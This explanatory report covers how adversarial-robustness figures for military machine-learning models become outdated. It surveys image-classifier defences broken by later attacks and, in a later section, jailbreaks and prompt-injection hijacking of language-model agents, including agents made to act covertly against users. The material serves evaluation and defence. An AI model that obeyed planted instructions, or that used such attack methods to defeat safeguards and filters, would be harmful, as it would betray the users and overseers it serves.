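# How Adversarial Robustness Figures for Military AI Go Out of Date, and When to Test Again

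## What a robustness figure measured at acceptance says

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It matters to armed forces because their opponents have a reason to try this. A military buyer can therefore require a certain level of robustness as a condition of purchase. Before delivery, a test team attacks the model, counts how often it still gives the right answer, and enters the result in the acceptance record as the robustness figure. The figure depends on which attacks the team ran, and researchers keep publishing new ones.

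In an invented example, a defence ministry buys an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, to sort overhead imagery. The classes might be those in HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, a guide to attacking such a classifier with software from a US defence test programme: building, construction site, engineering vehicle, fishing vessel, oil tanker and vehicle lot. The contract requires the model to classify at least 55% of test images correctly under attack. The test team measures 60% on 100 images, and the ministry accepts delivery. A year later a research group publishes a new attack. Someone adds it to the test and runs it on the unchanged model with the same 100 images, and the figure is now 50%. The 60% may have been wrong, may have gone out of date, or may only ever have described the older attacks, depending on exactly what the test team measured.

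### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that the model gets it wrong, usually by a change so small that a person would still get it right. In the notation of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the attacker starts with a classifier f and an image x with true label y, and looks for an image x′ close to x such that f(x′) ≠ y. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, f(x′) = t, such as "fishing vessel" for an image of an oil tanker. A model can also mistake harmless objects for threats, which HEART's *DoD Tutorial* warns sets off needless alerts and may help a situation escalate.

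The most common way to find x′ is projected gradient descent, which uses the same kind of calculation as training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise the loss. It computes which way to change each pixel, takes a small step, pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Random noise is a poor substitute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a model that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for that failure deliberately.

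Attackers also do not need to edit the image file. A catalogue of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. It also lists radar and infrared pictures among the image data that the field studies.

The threat model defines "too far from the original". It is the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, may change, and knows. For images, a common rule is that no pixel may move by more than 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that rules of this kind match real threats poorly, but they argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. If they are right, a low figure under a pixel rule is more informative to a military buyer than a high one. Only later attacks that obey the rule can lower the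 figure. If someone fools the ministry's classifier with a large printed pattern on a ship's deck, that may be a very good reason to stop using the classifier. But it does not lower the figure the team measured under the 8-step rule, because the buyer chose a threat model that left out printed patterns.

Attackers are classed by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can do little or nothing beyond submitting inputs and reading the answers, and gray-box covers everything between. There are two reasons to run white-box tests even when a military model is secret. First, according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker with no queries at all can train a substitute model, attack the substitute, and use the altered images against the real one. Second, the model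 may leak, since captured equipment may contain a complete copy. A white-box test, if done well, covers both weaker attackers and an opponent who has the parameters, whereas a black-box test covers only the weaker attackers.

White-box access also permits adaptive attacks, which testers design or tune against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without them to be of very limited use. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a problem for a buyer who wants a repeatable procedure. A fixed attack suite gives a number that two laboratories can compare, but it leaves out the attack that a determined opponent would build for this one model.

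A supplier might propose a threat model that limits the opponent to a hundred attack steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reject artificial limits of this sort in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They say that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. The description of the test should state how much computing effort the testers used, but a buyer should be slow to assume that an enemy will use no more.

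### Acceptance, and the numbers that go with it

*Subpart 46.1* (2026) of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised representative of the government takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, as partial or complete performance of the contract. Test and evaluation, the defence term for measuring a system against its requirements, supplies the evidence for that decision. The robustness figure binds the supplier only if the contract makes it a requirement. If the model falls short, the government can still take it under the regulation's conditional acceptance, with a date by which the contractor must correct the problem. In both cases, the government decides using the evidence available on the day of the decision.

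The figure is usually robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, defines this as the fraction of data points on which the classifier is correct for all perturbations that the threat model allows. Calculating it exactly is generally intractable, even for very small networks, so testers run attacks and count the images on which every attack failed. An image that survives may be one that no attacker could break, or one for which the testers did not find the right change. The count does not distinguish between them.

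Some suppliers will quote an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The denominator needs checking, because practice varies on whether to count images that the model got wrong before any attack.

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound alters the model's output on a given input. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. A correct proof remains valid whatever attacks people invent later. One technique, randomized smoothing, takes the most likely answer under added noise, but NIST notes that it lowers accuracy and typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification, which analyses the network itself, scales poorly. The proofs also apply only to specific inputs, as Carlini and colleagues stress, so they do not cover new images from the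 field.

### Why a new attack can only lower the figure

Let S be a suite of attacks and let R(S) be the share of test inputs on which the model is correct without any attack and stays correct against every attack in S. Now add a new attack b. Each image has one more hurdle to clear. Some images may drop out of the count, and none can come back in. True robust accuracy, R*, is what would remain after every change that the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of, so it can't be higher than either number:

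R* ≤ R(S ∪ {b}) ≤ R(S)

The figure measured at acceptance is the right-hand term of the inequality. It is an upper bound on the model's robustness, but the inequality doesn't determine how far below that bound the true robustness is.

In the ministry's case the model classifies 90 of the 100 images correctly without attack. Suite A, the one in the acceptance test, leaves 60 correct. The new attack B, run alone, leaves 65. On its own B is the weaker of the two, and a supplier might well say that it changes nothing. Here is how the 90 images divide:

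| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong under A | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 25 | 90 |

B succeeds on 10 of the 60 images on which A failed. An opponent can use whichever attack works on each image, so the model now withstands attack on 50 images, and R(A ∪ {B}) = 50%. The attack success rate, measured over the 90 images the model classified correctly without an attack, rises from 33% to 44%.

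The ten-point gap appears only if testers combine results image by image, taking the worst outcome over all attacks for each image and then averaging over the images, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Testers who computed one score per attack and kept the lowest would still report 60%. Those who averaged the two scores would report 62.5% and conclude that the model had improved. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the single strongest attack often comes very close to the image-by-image result, so a buyer should expect a smaller gap from another variant of an old attack. A new attack that works on a different principle could still produce a gap this large.

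The inequality needs certain conditions, and it is easy to break them without noticing.

Both tests must use the same inputs, because on a fresh draw of 100 images, a model whose long-run figure is 60% will score anywhere between roughly 50% and 70% by chance. R* in the formula is likewise specific to the images in the test set, and a small test set is an unreliable guide to the images the model will process in service.

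Both tests must also use the same threat model. If the second team allows 12 brightness steps and the first allowed 8, a lower robustness figure is not evidence that the attacks have improved.

The model must also be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input every time. A randomised classifier's decisions can vary between runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. This is one reason Croce and colleagues keep such models off their benchmark. Testers can fix the random seed. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) did this for some defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* to find out how much of the protection came from randomness. But the result then applies only to that seed, and the model will not run with a fixed seed in service.

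Many attacks begin from a random starting point, so a second run of suite A might miss a change that the first run found, and the robustness figure would rise slightly. Testers can easily prevent this by saving the altered images that succeeded and testing them again, because a deterministic model that failed on one of them will fail on it again.

### Model, environment or attacks

Besides new attacks, changes to the model or its operating environment can make a figure out of date. The supplier may have retrained the model, compressed it for a smaller processor, or rewritten the code that resizes the images. The environment may have changed from desert to snow, or from one camera to another, so that the test images no longer resemble the ones the model receives. Croce and colleagues found that models in *RobustBench* with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher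 robust accuracy on shifted versions of them. A buyer can use this finding to rank candidates, but not to determine what one model's figure would be in the new environment.

Or the attacks may have changed while the model and its surroundings stayed the same. Expiry is hardest to judge in this case, because nothing in the system gives a warning. A checksum reveals a changed model, and a test on labelled field images reveals a changed environment, but neither reveals that someone has published a new attack or developed one in an enemy's laboratory. NIST observes that many defences rest on experience rather than proof, and so may be vulnerable to later discoveries by attackers. Such a discovery does not change R*. The weakness was already there at acceptance, so the buyer's estimate was too high from the start. The danger can still have grown since then, because a published method lets people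 exploit a weakness they could not have found themselves.

### What to write down beside the figure

If the record contains only "robust accuracy 60%", a reader two years later can't repeat the test or tell which of these changes has happened. The record needs at least the following.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact parameter file with its checksum, and all the software around it that affects the answer |
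| Test inputs | The images and labels, accuracy without attack, the outcome for each image under each attack, and the altered images that succeeded |
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, the permitted change and its size, the attacker's knowledge of the model |
| Suite version | Name and version of every attack, with the code of any adaptive attack |
| Effort spent | Steps, restarts, queries and other settings, and the time that people spent on adaptive attacks |
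| Date | The day the team fixed the suite and the day it ran the test |

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, with a single command that runs the full defence on an input. A buyer could ask a supplier for the same, under whatever secrecy the programme requires. The suite needs a version number because its contents can change while its name stays the same. For example, *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks in which each attack after the first runs only on images where the earlier ones failed. Croce and colleagues say they will switch to another standard method if one proves consistently stronger with a similar amount of computation.

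People are most likely to leave out effort, which can change the figure a lot. For one model on the benchmark, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reran one of its four component attacks with 30 random restarts instead of 1, and the figure fell to 7.40%. In the inequality, an attack with 30 restarts is a different member of S from the same attack with one. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps; if the attack then succeeds more often, the test stopped too early. A report can state these settings in one line. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of clothing images, gives 20 steps and three random restarts, with the worst result for each image.

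The ministry's entry could then read: 60 of 100 images correct; untargeted white-box attacks; no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255; suite A, version 1.0, 1,000 steps and 10 restarts; the model's checksum; and the two dates. The test software could supply some of this, since HEART lists metadata for quality assurance among its features. The date on which the team finalized the suite deserves its own line, because the 60% does not cover any attack published after that day.

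## Defences whose reported robustness fell under later attacks

Since at least 2015, researchers have published robustness figures for new defences, and other researchers have then lowered those figures with stronger attacks. A defence here is a change to a model's training, its structure or the software around it that should make the model harder to fool. Its inventors attack it themselves, publish a figure and often release their code. A military buyer who re-ran an old acceptance test with newer attacks would be doing much the same thing as the later researchers, so this record is a useful public guide to how far the ministry's 60% might fall.

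It is a rough guide. Inventors want to report high robustness, and an independent acceptance team may attack harder than they do. People who re-test may also pick defences they expect to break. The most useful studies tested every defence in a group, or chose their defences before running any attacks, because they show how common the falls are as well as how large.

Most of the image research uses four public datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of many more kinds of object. Nearly all the CIFAR figures below from 2018 on come from tests that used roughly the ministry's 8-step pixel rule.

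### Image classifiers, 2015 to 2024

Defensive distillation is an early case. Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues proposed it in November 2015 in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and one of the five worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their method trains one network in the normal way, then trains a second on the probabilities the first gives to each class. In their tests, it cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

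Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in July, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that the defence also withstood another published attack. That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the defence on MNIST for *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It was a slightly altered version of the inventors' own attack, which had failed only because distillation produces very large numbers inside the network. The altered attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, though Carlini and Wagner admit that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. In August, their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

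In July 2016, a supplier could have cited two published attacks that the defence withstood, even though a small change to one of them was enough to defeat it. Carlini and Wagner trained a new copy of the network, so they re-tested the method rather than the original model. The same is true of several cases below, and it makes them slightly weaker evidence about a frozen model. Here the drop in robustness is so large that this hardly matters.

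In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept to the threat model each defence's inventors had chosen, and defeated six completely and one partly. Their results date from February of that year.

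Later attacks reduced the accuracy of most of these defences to zero or near zero. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, went from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Another defence resizes each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and pads the edges. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, 32.8% remained correct under its inventors' strongest attack, and none did under the new one. A set of image transformations, including one that rebuilds the picture from pieces of clean pictures, had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, but the new attack reduced it to 0%. Defense-GAN still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that the principle behind it offers no protection and that imperfections in the implementation hindered their attack.

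The result for thermometer encoding should worry a buyer more than the scores of 0%. This defence replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which means training the model to classify attacked images correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The combination scored 30% in the re-test, while adversarial training alone scored 47% in the same study. A buyer who paid for the encoding as an improvement would have received a weaker model than one without it.

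Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences whose reported robustness held up under later attacks. The other was a variant of it, whose inventors had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, with a limit on pixel changes half as large. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 15% and attributed the small drop to the inventors having used a strong attack in their own tests.

Croce and Hein then did the same thing on a much larger scale in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (March 2020). They introduced AutoAttack, the suite that *RobustBench* uses, and ran it on over 50 models from 35 papers. They kept the settings fixed and did not tune anything to each defence, so their study closely matches what a buyer would do with a standard suite.

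Of 49 deterministic models, 48 scored lower than originally reported. The exception scored 52.84% against a reported 52.81%, and its original evaluation had already used an attack with 180 restarts. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, including eight that lost more than 30, while nearly all the others lost less than seven. An MNIST model with a reported 64.25% and a CIFAR-10 model with a reported 31.4% both dropped to zero. All nine results for defences with a random component were also below the reported figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

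A buyer who ranked the CIFAR-10 models by published robust accuracy in early 2020 would have put two models at the top, with 68.7% and 66.9%, that scored 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained model from 2018 beat them both, falling only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The model ranked third, with a published 62.5%, scored 59.53% and came out best. The defences with the highest published figures therefore included some of the weakest, and because the falls varied so much, a buyer could not choose correctly by subtracting a few points from every bid.

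One MNIST model in the study came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy under attack cannot be below 93.32% for the threat model and test images used. Its reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so no future attack under the same conditions can lower it by more than another 0.64 points. Most of the other models have no such guarantee. One of them had a reported accuracy of 52.4% but scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, and it appears to be the *RobustBench* model whose accuracy fell further when Croce and colleagues added restarts.

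Some of the comparisons are inexact because a few papers had calculated their figure on only part of the test set, and because Croce and Hein trained a model with the inventors' code where the original was unavailable. The count also omits defences from several groups that did not answer their requests or could not supply a model. There is little reason to think those defences would have done better than the rest.

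Large falls continued after 2020, even though developers could by then run AutoAttack on their defences before publishing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) ran it on the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which shows the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of its internal layers. In August 2024 they reported robustness of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which they said were 5 and 9 points above the best earlier results.

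Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested this defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The inventors had not released their larger models, so Zhang and colleagues used the official code to train their own, without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, these models had a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, consistent with the results in the inventors' code repository. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 is 62% to 11%, because the 72% figure belongs to a model that the re-testers did not have. They also did not attack the adversarially trained version. They averaged over ten runs because the defence is random, but used only 100 test images, so the results could easily be off by several percentage points, though not by 50.

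An ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps lowered the robustness figure on CIFAR-10 to 54.0%, already below AutoAttack's result. Adapting the attack to the way the defence combines its predictions lowered the figure to 32.6%, averaging over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and more computation with a few known refinements lowered it to 11.3%. A test team that stopped at any of these points could have defended the figure it wrote in the acceptance record.

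The first version of the re-testers' report gave the wrong drop in robustness because a bug let the attack change pixels by more than the rule allowed. Fort found the bug. The corrected version also includes results from a separate group that had been attacking the defence at the same time. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final altered images and checking them against the original model with a separate program. A military supplier whose robustness figure has just collapsed has good reason to ask for those images, and the buyer has good reason to share them, since a faulty attack could lead it to reject a sound model.

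### Object detectors, printed patches, and overhead or radar imagery

Many military tasks need an object detector, which finds and outlines each object in a scene, rather than a classifier of thumbnail photographs. An opponent usually cannot edit the image file, but may place a printed patch, a pattern meant to mislead the model, on or near an object. None of the re-tests described above used a detector, a patch, or overhead or radar imagery. There appear to be no public figures for a fielded military model's robustness before and after a later attack. A defence ministry that had re-attacked an accepted model would have reason to keep the result secret, so the lack of published falls in robustness is not evidence that fielded models have stayed robust.

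As with the pixel rule, a new attack can only lower a robustness figure for patch attacks, but the CIFAR-10 image record is not enough to predict how far. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but cannot change the others, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. These constraints might leave fewer weaknesses for an attacker to find. They might also make the weaknesses harder for the acceptance team to find, in which case the first figure would overstate robustness by more and later fall further.

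Failures are also harder to count for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a detector can miss a vehicle, report one that is not there, call a truck a tank, or draw the outline in the wrong place, and the test team has to decide which of these are failures. If two teams decide differently, their figures can differ by many points even if the attacks are the same. Differences in patch size, patch position and the range of viewing distances can also change the figures this much. An acceptance record therefore has to be more detailed for a detector than for a classifier before anyone can tell whether the detector's figure has fallen.

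Some indirect evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond small photographs. The robustness claims for two of the defences that fell to 0% in 2018 were based on ImageNet, whose pictures are larger and more varied than CIFAR's. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues found the same pattern in data other than pictures in their 2022 paper, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them, such as citations between papers, and an attacker fools it by adding or removing links.

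Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks and, before running any experiments, picked seven to test, usually the most cited of each kind. All seven were less robust than reported, and some did worse than a network with no defence. Changes equal to 5% of the links cut one defended network's accuracy to 9%. The first working attack took about half an hour to build for one defence and three days for another, so an opponent with a small technical staff could build either.

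This evidence only weakly supports any forecast about a ship detector or a radar classifier, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on a supplier who claims that such a model's robustness figure will not change.

### Language models and agents

For language models, the evidence is more recent and the figures are usually attack success rates, so a higher number is worse. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it break its maker's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Researchers also call this agent hijacking when the model is working as an agent, using tools on someone's behalf. An armed force that lets an agent read intercepted or open-source documents gives its opponents a way to plant such instructions.

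*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains an unusually clear case, because the model stayed the same and only the attacks changed. It was published on 17 January 2025 and updated that December. CAISI staff tested an agent in AgentDojo, a public test environment built at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. The agent ran on the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which had been among the models most resistant to hijacking on AgentDojo.

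The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against this model 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers, to develop new attacks for the model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings.

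The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor. A buyer who compared the two versions on those attacks would have seen that improvement but would not have known how much of the weakness remained.

CAISI also showed that the measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. Across five harmful tasks, a single attempt at each succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried the same attacks 25 times each, the average rose to 80%, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next and each attempt is another chance to succeed. For an agent, the "effort spent" line in the acceptance record has to state how many attempts the testers made and whether one success among them counts as a successful attack.

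*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest re-test of language-model defences described here. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Using automated attacks and human testers, they raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

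The defences fall into four types. Some add protective wording to the model's instructions. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Other defences train the model on known attacks. Meta SecAlign, which appeared in July 2025, reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the re-test three months later found a rate of 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, had a 100% success rate on a standard set of harmful requests.

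Filters, which are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs, did slightly better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

The last type relies on a check that the attacker does not know about. Attacks on MELON, for example, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points in that test, a benefit that a military buyer will lose once the design leaks.

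Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages across defences, because they tested each defence using the procedure from its original paper. They also used plenty of computing power. In their view, if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break a defence in a day, that defence should not count as secure in the sense that encryption is.

The human testers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. If that holds more widely, testing only with automated attacks, even adaptive ones, will overstate a language model's robustness.

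Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a later public competition against 13 then-current models. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, in which the agents used office-type tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with at least one success against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by one of the partners, adds that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

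The success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are far below 81% or 96%, partly because the organisers divided successes by all attempts, including exploratory ones. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. (The organisers left four trial scenarios out of the results.) For most purposes the count by scenario is closer to what a military buyer needs, because an opponent can fail many times and still get in. Successes also continued at a fairly steady rate for every model, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

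These results show how attacks found on one model can affect the figure for another, though they do not measure a fall, because the organisers had no earlier figure for each model under the same conditions. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Only 44 attacks in this set had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 before the rerun, but those worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. A buyer's figure may therefore go out of date because of research on a model that somebody else owns, particularly if that model is harder to attack.

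Saved attacks worked less reliably on agents than they do on a deterministic image classifier. Many failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally succeeded against, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. A single failed replay on an agent is therefore poor evidence that a weakness is gone.

The competition let attackers see the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly which harmful action to aim for, which is more than attackers usually know. The organisers also limited each attack to one turn, switched off extended reasoning on most models, and could not control how participants spread their effort. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The attackers' level of access supports that description, but more skilled attackers with the same access could still succeed more often.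 The researchers plan to repeat the competition every quarter.

An earlier and larger contest shows how much the reported success rate depends on which attacks are counted. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million attacks over one month on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded, or roughly 3%. They then used the data to build a test set whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents they tested. Both figures are accurate, so a supplier could quote 3% and a critic nearly 100% from the same contest.

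### The main cases by date

The table lists cases that have figures from both before and after a re-test, ordered by re-test date. "Accuracy" is robust accuracy and "success" is attack success rate. For the Ensemble defence, the earlier figures are the AutoAttack results on the models that the re-testers attacked.

| Defence or model | Earlier figure | Later figure | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, MNIST | 0.45% success, November 2015 | 96.4%, July 2016 | Carlini and Wagner |
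| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% accuracy, 2018 conference paper | 9%, February 2018 | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% accuracy, 2018 conference paper | 30%, February 2018 | *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* |
| Adversarial training alone, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% accuracy, 2018 | 44.04%, March 2020 | Croce and Hein |
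| CIFAR-10 model with the highest reported figure | 68.7% accuracy, 2020 | 36.45%, March 2020 | Croce and Hein |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 | 62% accuracy, defence published August 2024 | 11%, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-100 | 48% accuracy, defence published August 2024 | 14%, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Agent on upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% success with existing attacks, model released October 2024 | 81% with new attacks, January 2025 | CAISI |
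| Meta SecAlign, AgentDojo | 2% success, July 2025 | 96%, October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues |

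## Weak original tests, new attack methods and the rate of decline

Most of the falls in that table are of tens of percentage points, and several came within a year of the defence's publication. A figure can fall because the original test was poor, or because someone has since invented an attack that no tester could have used at the time, so these falls do not necessarily mean that the ministry's own 60% will be worthless by next spring. Spending more on the acceptance test fixes the first problem, but only a later re-attack can catch the second.

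Many falls have both causes, and it helps to split them. Let A be the suite that the team ran at acceptance. Let A⁺ be the strongest suite, including A, that it could have put together that day from public methods, and let N be the methods published since. Then

R(A) − R(A⁺ ∪ N) = [R(A) − R(A⁺)] + [R(A⁺) − R(A⁺ ∪ N)]

The difference R(A) − R(A⁺) is the weak-test loss, and R(A⁺) − R(A⁺ ∪ N) is the new-attack loss. Suppose the ministry reruns the methods in suite A with more restarts and gets 54%, and adding the new attack B lowers this to 50%. The extra restarts would have revealed six of the ten lost points on the day of acceptance. The model would then have missed the contract's 55%, and the ministry could have refused delivery.

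A team can only estimate A⁺ afterwards, by running old methods harder. Anything it overlooks will usually be counted in the new-attack loss, so teams tend to overestimate the damage from new attacks.

### Attacks that testers could have run at the time

Tramèr and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that original tests were weak. They attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and, using only techniques that were already well known, reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its inventors had claimed. The 13 are not a random sample, because they were chosen to illustrate different ideas. But the team reported the result for every defence it chose, so no failed attacks were left out.

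The developers of almost all 13 defences had run adaptive attacks themselves. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences whose developers did this rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of these defences would therefore have met a contract that required only "adaptive attacks". A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. All the developers who replied agreed that the attacks worked; one team did not reply.

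The 2018 re-test of nine defences is a more mixed case, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to develop new techniques for it. One of these, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), is used against defences that contain a step, such as rounding, for which the attacker cannot calculate how a small change in a pixel affects the answer. The attack runs the real defence forwards, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when working out which way to change the pixels. Testers could not have looked BPDA up in 2017, but by 2020 Tramèr and colleagues were listing it as background knowledge. So if BPDA defeats a model accepted in 2017, the loss of robustness is largely due to a new attack, whereas the testers of a model accepted in 2020 should have found the weakness themselves.

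Some testers were still getting BPDA wrong in 2024. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence accepted by one of the top computer security conferences. The inventors' evaluation code used BPDA where it did not belong. Carlini corrected this by changing one line, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. When he told the inventors, they added a new component to the defence. The new evaluation code omitted BPDA where the attack needed it, and changing one line broke the defence again. The inventors later sent a third version with about 300 lines of changes, which Carlini broke by disabling one line.

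A buyer could have rejected this defence without running an attack, using two checks that take a few minutes and need only the supplier's own numbers. First, its inventors claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker can change each pixel by up to half of the full brightness range. Such an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, and since there are ten digits, no model can then be right more than about 10% of the time. Second, the inventors reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a correct test cannot give a higher figure under attack.

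The falls in language-model robustness also seem to come mostly from weak original tests. Nasr and colleagues say researchers now commonly test a defence by reusing a fixed set of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model. They judge that this makes the testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was ten years ago. CAISI's hijacking test looks like another weak original test. The 11% came from stock attacks, and nothing obvious would have stopped a capable red team from writing the stronger ones when the model was released.

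### Two frozen models and the attacks on them

Measuring the new-attack loss by itself requires a fixed model, a strong first test, and a dated record of later attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) came close to this when they invited anyone to attack a CIFAR-10 model, as they had already done for an MNIST model in *mnist challenge*. Both models were adversarially trained. The organisers first kept the parameters secret but published a checksum, then released the parameters and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks. Contestants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers checked that the changes were allowed and ran the model on the altered images.

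The MNIST leaderboard is the longer of the two. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table begins with the strongest attack the organisers entered and then lists every improvement.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy | Points lost since November 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
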